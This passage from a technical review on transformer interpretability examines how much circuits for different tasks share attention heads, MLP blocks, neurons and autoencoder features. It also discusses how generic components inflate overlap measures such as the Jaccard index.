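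Because a block contains many neurons, a circuit described in terms of blocks can also look more consistent across inputs than it is. A block may score highly on every addition problem because some of its neurons respond to the digits, even if different digits activate different neurons.

It also limits what we can learn from the overlap between tasks. A task's neuron circuit leaves out about 96% of the neurons selected on a typical example, and Li and Subramani don't report how much these omitted neurons overlap between tasks. The same neurons could be selected on both an addition problem and an IOI prompt without being selected often enough to enter either task's circuit.

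Hanna and colleagues compared ten tasks and also found generally low overlap at the neuron level, but their "neurons" are single dimensions of a component's output vector, not the units inside an MLP block. They scored each dimension by multiplying its change by its slope, without summing the products across dimensions. Many MLP neurons write to each of these dimensions, so the result supports the general point that smaller units overlap less but doesn't confirm it for MLP neurons.

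Low overlap also doesn't prove that two circuits work differently. Nikankin and colleagues studied models that take images as well as text, using five tasks that they posed in both forms, such as counting objects in a list or in a picture. Their circuits consisted of attention heads and single MLP neurons. Neurons vastly outnumber heads, so the team computed overlap separately for each and averaged the two. They also corrected for chance:

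> normalised overlap = (overlap − random overlap) / (1 − random overlap)

The parts of the text and image circuits that process the question had a normalised overlap of only 12%, but swapping them between the two circuits had little effect on faithfulness, so different heads and neurons could perform similar functions. Likewise, the specificity gap shows which neurons a model relies on for a task, but two tasks could rely on different neurons that carry out similar operations.

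### Splitting the model into features

If superposition spreads features over many neurons, features might be better units than neurons for comparing tasks. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned set. They usually interpret each vector as a feature of the input.

Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma 2 2B with published autoencoders for the residual stream after each layer, which gave them 425,984 features. The results were close to those for neurons:

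| | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of a task circuit | 2,242 | 226 |
| Share of an example's circuit that is also in the task circuit (mean) | 9.4% | 17.3% |
| Specificity gap, as a share of original accuracy | 29.7% | 28.3% |

Features were slightly more consistent than neurons, mostly because the share for addition rose from 4% to 41%. Feature circuits did similar damage with about a tenth as many units. Using larger autoencoders for three of the tasks didn't make the circuits more consistent.

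The IOI circuit contained 256 features that recurred in at least half of the examples. Removing all of them left accuracy at 100%. But when Li and Subramani removed each example's own top 10% of features, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20, so its probability fell by a factor of at least 160,000. They conclude that the recurring features encode the prompt template, while the features that pick out the right name differ between examples.

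If so, a circuit made of very small units can still consist mostly of general support for the prompt. However, the template cannot be the whole explanation, because the two IOI prompts share it and a feature that is equally active on both scores zero. The 256 features must also respond to the change of names, perhaps by becoming slightly more or less active.

The two removals also differ in size. Between 10,700 and 31,100 features get a score on each example, so the top 10% is at least 1,000 features, about four times the 256 in the recurring set. The larger removal might do more damage partly because of its size. The 256 recurring features all come from circuits for a single task, IOI, so they are generic across IOI prompts but not necessarily across tasks.

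The features come from the residual stream, which also holds the output of attention heads, so they don't show what MLP blocks do by themselves.

### What could a block do for every task?

Researchers have proposed several jobs for MLP blocks. These proposals make different predictions about whether tasks should share neurons as well as blocks.

If blocks store facts, different tasks would usually need different neurons. In this account, a neuron's row detects something in the stream, such as the name of a country, and its column adds associated information, such as the capital. In support of this account, Dai and colleagues (2022) used integrated gradients to find "knowledge neurons" in BERT, an older language model, and Meng and colleagues (2022) edited specific facts by changing MLP weights. Fact storage could explain why the circuits for science questions include many blocks. It is less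 clear why IOI would need stored facts, because the answer is in the prompt.

Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, argues that in the last MLP block of GPT-2 small, such neurons route information instead of storing it, by which he means that the block adjusts a prediction that earlier parts of the model have already built. He repeated the method of Dai and colleagues on 20 factual prompts and took the top 20 neurons for each. Eight neurons were in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, which would be odd if each neuron stored a particular fact. Zeroing the top 20 raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average, because these neurons were pushing the prediction towards common words like "the" and "in".

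He also added up the output of most of the block's neurons on 160 factual prompts to see whether they could produce the answer by themselves. The right token ranked in the top ten for only 18 prompts, mostly ones with few possible endings, such as "300,000 km per", where the answer is "second". For a prompt about the capital of France, "Paris" ranked 6,092nd.

This is good evidence against fact storage in that block, but it doesn't show that MLP blocks in general do routing. Balogh examined all 12 layers and found nothing comparable before the last one. He accepts earlier evidence that blocks in middle layers help to promote the right fact. The MLP blocks that recur in circuits are found at all depths, so most of them need another explanation. His analysis also covers only one small model and one kind of text. He describes the routing scheme as a summary of when neurons are active, not as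 a causal mechanism, since zeroing the neuron that best indicates which route is in use changes perplexity by less than 0.1%.

Another proposal is that blocks turn tokens into representations that later layers can use, as the first block of GPT-2 small seems to do when it extends the embedding. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives examples from deeper layers, in a circuit for choosing between "has" and "have" after phrases like "The secretaries near the cars". One neuron there responds to plural nouns in several languages, another to words like "each" and "every one", and a third is active before forms of the verb "be".

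These labels describe the text on which a neuron is most active, not its causal role. Still, they suggest how two tasks could share a block but few neurons. The same block could supply information about digits for addition and about nouns for verb agreement. A plural-noun neuron would be useful for any task that depends on grammatical number, but not for addition.

### Neurons that adjust confidence

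The last MLP block may also adjust how confident a prediction is, whatever the task. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) studies two kinds of neuron that do this. Entropy neurons change how widely the model spreads its probability over tokens. Token-frequency neurons move these probabilities towards or away from each token's overall frequency.

One experiment ran Pythia 410M on 100 sequences, each made of 100 tokens repeated once. During the repeat, the model can predict each token by copying. Four of the six token-frequency neurons tested became much more active in this setting. For three of those four, replacing the neuron's activation with an average made the model significantly less certain than doing the same to random neurons did.

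Undoing the change in one of the three neurons slightly increased the error on tokens the model had predicted well, and reduced it by a larger amount on tokens it had predicted badly. The neuron seems to make the model more confident, which lowers the error when the prediction is right and raises it when the prediction is wrong.

A neuron like this could affect the score on any task without helping to choose the answer. Suppose "Mary" has a logit of 4, "John" has a logit of 2, and no other tokens compete. The probability of "Mary" is 0.88. If a neuron halves both logits, the probability falls to 0.73 and the logit difference falls from 2 to 1, but "Mary" is still the top answer.

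Whether attribution detects such a neuron depends on the corrupted prompt. If the two names swap roles, the model should be about equally confident on both prompts, so the neuron's activation would hardly change. If a third name replaces the repeated one, the prompt no longer shows which of the two original names is correct, so the model's confidence drops and the neuron could get a substantial score.

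Some of the behaviour that Balogh calls routing may also be calibration of the model's confidence. He found seven neurons in the last block that are each active on 79% to 91% of tokens. When none of them is active, the block raises the average probability of the correct next token by 0.187. When all seven are active, the block lowers that average by 0.020, but it still moves the correct token into first place more often than out of it.

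### Always active is not the same as causally important

Other studies have found that many neurons are active regardless of the task. *SelectInfer* (2026) ran Llama 3.2 3B on 100 prompts each for question answering, summarisation and translation, and selected the 40% of neurons in each layer with the largest activations. Any two tasks shared about 68% to 72% of these neurons, and all three shared about 60%. If overlap means the share of one task's set that is also in the others, random selection would give 40% for two tasks and 16% for three. *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that some neurons in Qwen3 4B were active on all 15 tasks.

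This is the same Llama model in which circuits for unrelated tasks shared very few neurons. The results are compatible because *SelectInfer* measures how active a neuron is, not whether it affects the answer. A neuron could be highly active on all three kinds of prompt but add a vector that later layers don't use. It could also provide constant support, as component T does, and attribution would miss it.

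Stricter selection leaves much less overlap. *RACE* (2026), a method for estimating how consistently neurons function, selected the top 1% of neurons in each of three domains, including Python programming and general text. Only 8.5% of the MLP neurons selected in at least one domain were selected in all three. That is still far more than chance, since three random picks of 1% would almost never have a neuron in common.

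For neurons in attention layers, the figure was 26.4%. This reverses the pattern for whole components, where MLP blocks recur much more often than attention heads. The selection methods differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the reversal supports the idea that MLP blocks recur partly because of their size.

Some sparse-autoencoder features are also active on a large share of tokens. Researchers had worried that these *dense* features were by-products of training the autoencoder. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this by removing the dense features' directions and training new autoencoders on what was left. Few dense features appeared. We would expect them to reappear if the training procedure caused them, so the result suggests that dense features reflect something in the model itself.

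Sun and colleagues found that the dense features have several roles, including tracking position, marking parts of speech and regulating entropy. Almost any task could need these. These findings support the suggestion that information about position is part of what tasks share, though they don't show that MLP blocks write it.

However, the two IOI prompts have the same part of speech at every position, so features that encode only position or part of speech can't explain why MLP blocks are in the IOI circuit.

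The comparison of zero and mean ablation suggested that circuits matter mostly for outputs that vary between prompts. The neuron results suggest that much of this variation comes from different neurons in different tasks. To that extent, tasks share blocks only because the analysis treats each whole MLP block as one unit.

Unrelated circuits in Llama 3.2 3B share more neurons than chance predicts, and unit size can't explain the excess. These extra shared neurons vary between prompts and score highly on at least half of the examples in more than one task. Some of them may adjust confidence or carry other information that many tasks use. Li and Subramani report how many neurons each pair of circuits shares on average, but not which ones, so the same few neurons could recur in every pair, or each pair could share a different set.

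## How much do generic components inflate measured reuse?

If every circuit in a model contains the same 17 components, any two circuits overlap, even when their tasks are otherwise unrelated. The amount of overlap depends on how often each component appears and how large the circuits are.

### Expected overlap

Suppose component i enters a task's circuit with probability pᵢ, independently for each task. It is then in both of two circuits with probability pᵢ². Adding this up over all components gives the expected number that the circuits share:

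> expected number shared = Σ pᵢ²

The expected size of a circuit is Σ pᵢ, so the Jaccard index should be close to

> expected index ≈ Σ pᵢ² / (2 Σ pᵢ − Σ pᵢ²)

Because the frequencies are squared, common components count for much more than rare ones. A component found in every circuit adds 1 to the expected number shared. Twenty components that each appear in 5% of circuits also average one per circuit, but together they add only 0.05 to the expected number shared.

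The sum also splits into two parts, with N as the number of components in the model:

> Σ pᵢ² = N × (mean of p)² + N × (variance of p)

The first part is the overlap two circuits would have if their components were chosen uniformly at random. The second is the extra overlap that arises because some components appear in more circuits than others.

In a model with 700 components and circuits of 60, roughly the figures for Llama 3.2 3B, two circuits chosen at random would share about 5.1 components and have an index of 0.045. If every circuit instead contained the same 17 components, as in Llama 3.2 3B, and the other 43 were drawn at random from the remaining 683, two circuits would share the 17 plus about 2.7 others, and the index would rise to 0.20. Excluding the 17, it would be about 0.03.

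The effect is largest when circuits are small, because the common components then fill more of each circuit:

| Circuit size | Index with 17 components in every circuit | Index if all components are random | Index after leaving out the 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 60 | 0.20 | 0.045 | 0.03 |
| 140 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

In the real Llama 3.2 3B circuits, an average pair shares 30 components out of 87. The 17 components found in all six circuits, together with chance, account for about 20 of the 30. The other ten must come from components that appear in some of the circuits but not all. Fifteen components that each appear in five circuits would account for these ten, but so would a mechanism that only a few of the tasks share, and we can't tell which it is from the average alone.

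### When MLP blocks fill the circuit

Gemma 2 2B is the extreme case. If MLP blocks fill all 24 places in a circuit, any two circuits share at least 22 blocks and have an index of at least 0.85. Choosing the blocks at random would give an average index of 0.86.

The higher scores of MLP blocks relative to attention heads are enough to explain why 22 components are shared. Random picks from all 234 components would give an index of only 0.05, and the probability of sharing 22 would be below one in 10²⁵.

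The real Gemma circuits include a few heads and vary somewhat in size, and their average index is about 0.76. This is below the minimum in the all-MLP case, so the high figure alone doesn't show that the tasks share anything beyond a tendency to use MLP blocks. Studies that leave out MLP blocks avoid this particular problem. One found that the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium shares 78% of its heads with a coloured-objects circuit, though generic heads could still raise that figure.

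### Why almost every overlap looks significant

Researchers often test an overlap by asking how likely it would be if both circuits were uniform random picks. For circuits of size a and b in a model with N units, the probability of sharing exactly k is

> P(k) = C(b, k) × C(N − b, a − k) / C(N, a)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This is the hypergeometric distribution.

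In the example with 60 components, any two circuits share at least the 17 that every circuit contains. The test assigns a probability of about two in a million to an overlap of 17 or more, so every pair of tasks would pass, even pairs whose other 43 components are all different. The test correctly rejects the assumption that all components are equally likely to appear, but this result gives no information about the two tasks in particular.

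Hanna and colleagues used this test on their edge circuits and found that nearly all the overlaps were significantly above chance. They point out that the result depends on how one models a random circuit. Edge circuits are also so large that even tiny differences from chance become significant. Two circuits that each have 3% of the 1.6 million edges in Llama 3 8B would share about 1,440 edges by chance, with a standard deviation of about 37. Sharing 1,550 would be three standard deviations above chance, yet the index would rise only from 0.015 to 0.016.

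The same difficulty arises when the units are single parameters. Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing*, looked for circuits in GPT-2 by training a mask to select parameters that would together reproduce the model's classifications. Their tasks included judging statements such as "A cat is a kind of animal", making nouns agree with words like "this" and "these", and answering questions about risk aversion or extraversion.

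Ge and colleagues found that 13% to 18% of one circuit also appeared in another when each circuit contained 5% of the parameters, compared with 5% for a random mask. Because the circuits are the same size, these overlaps correspond to Jaccard indices of about 0.07 to 0.10, compared with 0.026 by chance.

A small common core would produce the similarities that Ge and colleagues call non-negligible. If a ninth of each circuit consisted of parameters that every circuit contains, and the rest were random, two circuits would overlap by 15%. A common core would also explain why the overlaps fall in such a narrow range. Some of the datasets are near-duplicates that test the same grammatical rule, but even their circuits overlap by no more than 18%. The risk-aversion circuit overlapped with the others more than most circuits did, which Ge and colleagues attribute to terms that are relevant in many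 contexts. It could also just contain more of the parameters that are common in all the circuits.

Most of any common core must lie in the attention and MLP weights, because there are too few normalisation parameters to contribute much. The 5% circuits contain 37% of the normalisation parameters, compared with only 4% of the attention parameters and 5% of the MLP parameters. But GPT-2 small has only about 38,000 normalisation parameters out of 124 million, so even if every circuit kept the same 37% of them, they would add less than half a percentage point to the overlap. Ge and colleagues describe the 37%, 4% and 5% figures as shares of the circuit, but they must be shares of each layer type, because the corresponding figures for one of the 50% circuits add up to 123%.

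Some of the measured reuse may come from the mask training. When Chang and Bergen trained masks on models with random weights, the masks still favoured the first MLP block.

### What happened when the shared network was removed

A direct way to measure the inflation is to remove the common part and recompute the overlap. Hanna and colleagues removed their "MLP backbone", and the median index fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. They don't specify which edges they removed, so it's unclear whether this small drop means the backbone has little effect. The removed edges can't have been only those common to every circuit. Each circuit lost at least half its edges, so if all the lost edges were shared, any two circuits would have started with an index of at least a third.

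The circuit sizes lead to the same conclusion. A set of edges common to every circuit can't be larger than the smallest circuit. The circuit for subject–verb agreement has 0.71% of the edges on average, and the one for coloured objects has 3.00%. Removing a common set would therefore leave the coloured-objects circuit with at least three quarters of its edges.

The team probably removed every edge that starts or ends at a block in the backbone. In Llama 3 8B that would be about 65,000 edges, enough to make up half of a circuit, but many of those edges would belong to only one or a few tasks. For example, two circuits of 1,000 edges with an index of 0.11 share 198 edges. If each loses 500 edges and the index falls to 0.10, they share 91. The removal has then taken 107 shared edges and 393 unshared edges from each circuit.

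Hanna and colleagues conclude that the backbone accounts for most of the overlap. On these figures, it makes up slightly more than half of the shared edges, but removing it hardly changes the index because this also removes a similar proportion of the unshared edges.

The result therefore doesn't measure how much the common edges inflate the index, but a rough calculation suggests the effect is small. If two circuits each contain 2% of the edges in Llama 3 8B, or about 32,000, removing all 496 edges between MLP blocks would lower an index of 0.11 to about 0.10. Those 496 include almost all the common edges. The effect can be much greater in circuits made of whole components, because a few common components can make up a quarter or more of the circuit.

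### Three ways to correct for it

One possible correction is to drop the common core. Two others are to give rare components more weight, as search engines do with rare words, and to compare the overlap with a baseline that keeps each component's inclusion frequency.

To compare them, suppose six tasks have circuits of 60 components each, including the 17 that every circuit contains. Tasks A and B also share ten components that carry out an operation the other four tasks don't need. The remaining components in each circuit are random. The index is then 0.31 between A and B, and 0.20 between C and D, two of the other tasks.

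**Dropping the core** means leaving out any component that appears in all six circuits. This lowers the index to 0.16 for A and B and to 0.03 for C and D, which makes the real similarity much easier to see. However, a component in five of the six circuits still counts in full. Which components are dropped also depends on the number of tasks. A component with a 90% chance of entering each circuit has a 53% chance of being in all six, but only a 35% chance of being in all ten if researchers add four more tasks.

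**Rarity weighting** treats frequency as a matter of degree. One version gives each component the weight

> weight = ln(number of tasks / number of circuits that contain the component)

and divides the total weight of the shared components by the total weight of those in either circuit. A component in all six circuits has a weight of 0, one in two circuits has 1.10, and one in a single circuit has 1.79. The index becomes 0.11 for A and B and 0.02 for C and D.

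This method gives the greatest weight to components that appear in only one task's circuit. Li and Subramani suggest that these components could be noise from the attribution method. Such noise would lower the weighted index even when two tasks share a mechanism.

**A frequency-keeping baseline** uses the same index but changes the overlap expected by chance. Researchers would shuffle which circuits contain each component without changing how many circuits it appears in or the size of any circuit. Ecologists use similar shuffles to test whether species occur together more often than their overall frequencies predict. In the example, the baseline predicts that any two circuits will share 20 components. C and D share about 20, but A and B share about 29.

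This baseline cannot test the average overlap between circuits, because shuffling never changes it. A component in n circuits is shared by n(n − 1)/2 pairs, whichever circuits they are. The method can therefore show that A and B share more than a typical pair, but not whether the typical pair shares a real mechanism. With only two circuits, the baseline would always match the observed overlap exactly.

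All three corrections fail in the same way if the ten components that A and B share are also in the other four circuits:

| Measure | C and D | A and B, if only they share the ten | A and B, if all six tasks share the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected index | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Index after dropping the core | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Index with rarity weighting | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Shared components above the frequency-keeping baseline | 0 | 9 | 0 |

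A and B use the same operation in both of the last two columns. Once the other tasks use it too, each correction treats it as generic, and A and B look no more alike than two unrelated tasks. This is the most serious drawback of dropping the core, because it discards computation that the tasks share. If every task in a study were multiple choice, for example, the core would include whatever the model uses to read the answer labels.

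Li and Subramani similarly suggest that training may lead models to develop reusable operations that support many behaviours. On that view, the core is worth studying for its own sake.

Their ablations also show that shared components can account for much of a circuit's importance. For each pair of tasks, they separated the components in both circuits from those in only one, using circuits made up of components selected on every example. On every task except addition, ablating the shared components reduced accuracy the most. The remaining components weren't especially specific to their own task, since ablating them usually harmed the other tasks at least as much. Addition was again the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25%. So removing the core doesn't necessarily leave the mechanism for a particular task.

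Another option is to weight components by their importance, but this may not help with generic ones. In pilot experiments, Hanna and colleagues compared circuits using the attribution scores themselves, and all the circuits came out very similar. They think this is probably because EAP-IG ranks edges better than it estimates the size of their effects. Another possible reason is that generic components score high on every task and dominate the comparison.

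### How much do circuits for the same task overlap?

To interpret an index of 0.2, it helps to know how much circuits overlap when the task stays the same. Rai and colleagues measured this for circuits made of the top 5% of edges, comparing variants of the same task that differed in complexity, wording or subject matter. The average index ranged from 0.30 to 0.66, depending on the task, the model and the kind of change. It was lowest for IOI in GPT-2 small when letters replaced the names, and highest for entity binding in Llama 3.1 8B when the number of boxes changed.

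Even circuits for the same kind of prompt differ considerably. When Rai and colleagues split the examples of one variant in half and found a circuit for each half, the index for the two circuits was 0.58. Two random sets of edges would have an index of 0.026.

Two circuits can also work equally well on each other's prompts despite low overlap. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuits for adding two numbers and adding three numbers had an index of only 0.36, yet both had faithfulness scores of 0.93 on two-number prompts and 0.90 on three-number prompts.

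Rai and colleagues' mixed datasets make it possible to put different tasks on the same scale. With EAP-IG, between 24% and 41% of the edges in a mixed circuit belonged to the circuits for both of the tasks in the mixture. Since every circuit keeps 5% of the model's edges, the two single-task circuits must share at least that proportion of their own edges. This works out to an index of at least 0.14 to 0.26, depending on the pair:

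| Circuits compared, top 5% of edges | Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.026 |
| Different tasks | at least 0.14 to 0.26 |
| Variants of one task | 0.30 to 0.66 on average |
| Two halves of one variant's examples | 0.58 |

The overlap between circuits for different tasks is therefore much closer to the overlap between variants of the same task than to the overlap between random sets of edges. An index of 0.25 would be almost ten times the chance level, but two different tasks can also reach it. To argue that two tasks share a mechanism, researchers need to compare their overlap with that of other pairs of tasks, not just with that of random circuits.

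This scale doesn't apply directly to other studies. Hanna and colleagues' median of 0.11 between tasks comes from smaller circuits of varying size. Li and Subramani's average of 0.56 would look typical of variants of one task on this scale, but it measures overlap between whole components, which overlap more easily than edges.

Generic edges also raise the overlap between variants of a task. In GPT-2 small, the IOI circuits for names and for letters share about 46% of their edges. The circuit for names also shares at least 27% of its edges with the circuit for completing a repeated sequence. More than half of the edges that the two IOI circuits share could therefore also be in the sequence circuit. Some of those edges may belong to a real shared mechanism, because IOI and sequence completion both rely on induction heads.

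## How can general infrastructure be told apart from a shared task mechanism?

Two tasks share a mechanism if the same components carry out an operation that both tasks need and some other tasks don't. An overlap score can show only that the components are the same. To find out whether they carry out the same operation in both tasks, and whether only some tasks need it, researchers have to change the components and see what happens.

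### Switches and dials

Philosophers of science face a similar problem in biology, where almost everything depends on many causes. In *Causation in Biology* (2010), James Woodward distinguishes two ways a cause can be specific. One is fine-grained influence, where the cause can take many states and different states produce different effects. A radio's tuning dial has this kind of influence over what we hear, while the on/off switch only determines whether we hear anything. The other is having few effects, so that changing the cause leaves most other things unchanged.

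We can measure the first kind in a language model by replacing a component's output with outputs it produces on other prompts. Suppose we take these outputs from eight IOI prompts with eight different answers and use each equally often. If the model always gives the answer to the prompt that the output came from, the component's state carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information about the model's answer. A component that can only be on or off carries at most one bit.

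The two kinds of specificity don't always go together:

| Component | Do its states select the answer? | Do only some tasks use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sink head that never leaves the sink | No | No, if the model needs its constant output |
| MLP 0 in GPT-2 small | Yes, at the token that changes | Probably not |
| Name mover head | Yes | Yes, tasks that involve copying |

A shared task mechanism must have a yes in both columns. Attribution scores help with the first column, because a component with constant output scores zero. They don't help with the second, so MLP 0 can look like part of the mechanism for every task.

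Carl Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) offers a test for whether a part belongs to a mechanism, a relation he calls constitutive relevance. Changing the part should change what the whole does, and setting the whole to work should change what the part does. A person can't do sums if their heart stops, but starting to do sums hardly changes what the heart does, so the heart is only a background condition for arithmetic.

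Attribution roughly applies both halves of this test, since the component's output must change with the prompt and the answer must depend on that output. But the clean and corrupted prompts pose the same task, so attribution never compares prompts that pose the task with prompts that don't. A component that processes whatever token it receives will therefore pass on every task, and telling it apart from a task mechanism requires comparing different tasks.

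### Names and colours

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) provides the best evidence for a shared mechanism. It compares IOI with a task called Colored Objects in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 attention heads. After one solved example, a Colored Objects prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask for the colour of the pencil. The model always answers with one of the three listed colours, but picks the right one only 49.6% of the time.

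Merullo and colleagues traced both circuits with path patching, starting from the heads that directly affect the answer and working backwards. They kept the top 2% of heads and found that 25 of 32, or 78%, were shared. They list four heads used only for IOI and three used only for Colored Objects, which brings the total to 32, so the 78% appears to be a Jaccard index. Two random sets of heads of the same sizes would share about two heads. MLP blocks can't have raised the 78%, because the team left them running and compared only heads.

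The heads also do similar jobs in the two tasks:

| Step | IOI | Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Find the repetition | Duplicate-token and induction heads detect the repeated name | Largely the same heads detect the repeated object |
| Steer the copying | Three inhibition heads mark the name to ignore | Three content gatherer heads mark the object in the question |
| Copy the answer | Mover heads copy the other name | Largely the same mover heads copy a colour |

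The middle step differs, but the team tested its role directly by stopping the content gatherers from attending to the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, about what guessing among three colours gives. Doing the same to three random heads from those layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

### Repairing the second task

The inhibition heads are also active on Colored Objects, but they spread their attention over all the listed colours and the answer to the solved example. Merullo and colleagues reasoned that if the copying part of the IOI circuit also works on colours, giving these heads a better target should improve the answers. They forced the three inhibition heads to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours. They did the same with a negative mover head, which lowers the logit of any token it attends to.

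| Heads changed | Accuracy on Colored Objects |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The model made no new mistakes. However, the accuracy figures are less impressive than they look because the researchers used the right answer to decide which colours to mark as wrong. Making a head that lowers logits attend to the wrong answers should help on any task with a list of options.

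The effect of the inhibition heads on the mover heads is better evidence. After the change, the mover heads gave 8.7% less attention to wrong colours on average and 2.7% more to the right one, and their contribution to the answer roughly tripled. Across the model, the heads whose contribution grew most tended to be those that already mattered most for copying, with a rank correlation of 0.69. The link between inhibition heads and mover heads therefore works on colours much as it does on names. The researchers could also steer the copying by choosing which tokens to inhibit.

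However, the intervention changed the four heads that belong only to the IOI circuit. In the unaltered model, the inhibition heads slightly hurt performance on Colored Objects, and replacing their outputs improved the logit difference by about 1% to 3%. The intervention shows that the model has an operation that would work for both tasks but normally uses it properly for only one. The evidence that the tasks already share a mechanism comes from the other heads, which have the same roles in both tasks without any intervention.

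The negative mover head also shows why researchers need to check a head's role separately on each task. On IOI it attends to the repeated name and is the most important single head for the logit difference. On Colored Objects it is close to an idle sink head, giving most of its attention to the first token and typically less than 5% to the colours.

### Two control tasks

Merullo and colleagues traced two more circuits to test whether any two tasks would share this many heads. One was for the greater-than task, where the model completes a year, and the other was for naming a country's capital. Only 17% to 25% of the components in these circuits were also in the IOI or Colored Objects circuits.

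That comparison makes the controls look more different than they are. Half or more of the components in the control circuits are MLP blocks, which the other two circuits exclude by design. The table counts only heads:

| Circuit | Heads | Also in IOI | Also in Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored Objects | 28 | 25 (89%) | – |
| Greater-than | 9 | 3 (33%) | 4 (44%) |
| Country's capital | 7 | 4 (57%) | 4 (57%) |

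IOI and Colored Objects still share far more with each other than either does with a control, which is evidence for a mechanism specific to the two tasks. But the gap is narrower, and some of the 25 shared heads are also used in other tasks. The greater-than circuit uses three of the shared induction heads, and the capitals circuit uses four of the shared mover heads to move the capital's name to the end of the prompt.

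No head appears in both control circuits, so none of the 25 is in all four circuits. Several tasks seem to use the shared heads in different combinations, with induction heads used for tasks with repetition and mover heads for tasks that copy an answer from elsewhere in the prompt. IOI and Colored Objects need both types, and the repetition determines what the model copies.

The control circuits share only one MLP block, block 14, even though MLP blocks dominate the shared core in other studies. This is probably because of how the team traced the circuits. In the greater-than task they followed paths only through the last token, while in the capitals task they followed them back to the country's name, where MLP 0 is particularly important. If they had also searched the greater-than circuit at the start year, they might have found MLP 0 there too, as such a search did in GPT-2 small.

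Merullo and colleagues chose Colored Objects because it seemed to need a strategy similar to IOI's. This choice makes for a fair test of their hypothesis, but it doesn't show how often two tasks share a mechanism.

### The overlap shrinks in larger models

Merullo and colleagues also looked at the ten heads with the greatest direct effect on each task's answer in two larger models. The tasks shared five of their top ten heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL.

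The heads' roles were more consistent across the two tasks than their rankings. In GPT-2 XL, four of the top IOI heads act as mover heads on both tasks and a fifth acts as a negative mover on both, but none of the five ranks in the top ten for Colored Objects. The team suggests that larger models have more ways to reach an answer, so two tasks are less likely to depend on exactly the same heads.

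The result shows that measuring overlap can miss a shared mechanism, because two tasks can use the same algorithm but rely mainly on different heads to carry it out. The comparison covers only the final step of each circuit, so it doesn't show whether the earlier steps also differ.

### Removing another task's circuit

The best evidence against reading overlap as a shared mechanism comes from ablation. If a task has its own mechanism, removing its own circuit should hurt it more than removing another task's circuit. Suppose removing the addition circuit costs addition 60 points of accuracy, while removing the other five circuits costs it 20 points on average. The specificity gap is then 40 points. For circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, Li and Subramani found almost no gap in most cases:

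| Model | EAP-IG gap (points) | RelP gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.4 | 13.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 1.1 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.7 | −1.0 |
| Average | 0.7 | 5.4 |

The average for RelP comes almost entirely from the Gemma models. Using mean ablation instead of zeroing gives similar averages of 1.6 and 6.9 points.

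Removing the IOI circuit damages addition about as much as removing the addition circuit does. This is strong evidence that circuits of this kind contain components that many tasks need, but much weaker evidence that they contain nothing specific to their task, because accuracy can't drop further once it reaches its floor. Every EAP-IG circuit in Llama 3.2 3B includes the same 14 MLP blocks, half of those in the model. If removing those blocks is enough to ruin addition, the two removals would do equal damage even if only addition used the rest of the addition circuit.

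Li and Subramani avoided this problem by removing only the components in one task's circuit but not the other's. Only addition had task-specific components. For Boolean logic, IOI and the coloured-objects task, removing the exclusive components hurt performance on the task itself barely more than removing a random set.

This test could still have missed some task-specific components. It used only components selected on all 1,000 examples, which leaves out heads that matter for only some kinds of example. It also counts a component as exclusive only if the other task's circuit lacks it. If the coloured-objects question and the science questions share heads for choosing an answer label, those heads would be part of a shared task mechanism, but they drop out of the exclusive set when the two tasks are compared.

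With a 1% cut, which keeps 3 to 12 components per example, the addition circuit is specific in most of the models. Larger circuits include more of the components that every task uses, and the difference disappears.

### Are the smallest circuits free of generic components?

The addition result might suggest that researchers can exclude generic components by keeping only the highest-scoring ones. If so, and if two tasks' circuits overlapped most when they were smallest, the overlap would look like a mechanism central to both tasks.

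But generic components can rank highest too. In Qwen3 4B, the average pair of tasks, counting both related and unrelated pairs, shares about 7 of 14 components (0.5) when each circuit keeps the top 1%, and 59 of 137 (0.43) when it keeps the top 10%. At 1%, the circuits for addition, Boolean logic and both sets of science questions consist entirely of MLP blocks. Apart from the two sets of science questions, these tasks have little in common, so the overlap is most likely because a few MLP blocks score highly on almost any prompt.

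In Gemma 2 2B, by contrast, the smallest addition circuit shares almost nothing with the others. In both Gemma models, it also lies mostly in the last few layers, while the smallest circuits for other tasks lie earlier. We therefore can't tell what kind of component is responsible from the size at which overlap peaks. This is true for circuits made of neurons too, since a neuron that responds to every prompt could rank near the top for every task. To find out, we can check whether the highest-ranked units also rank highly on unrelated tasks.

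### Could reuse be how models generalise?

A specificity gap is desirable only if tasks should have separate circuits. Li and Subramani suggest that training may favour reusable operations instead. In-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt, probably depends on such operations, because the model has to retrieve and combine items it has never seen together.

On this view, a component can be generic because it performs an operation that nearly every task needs. For example, a head that finds the relevant word in any prompt would have fine-grained influence on the answer, appear in every circuit and show no specificity gap.

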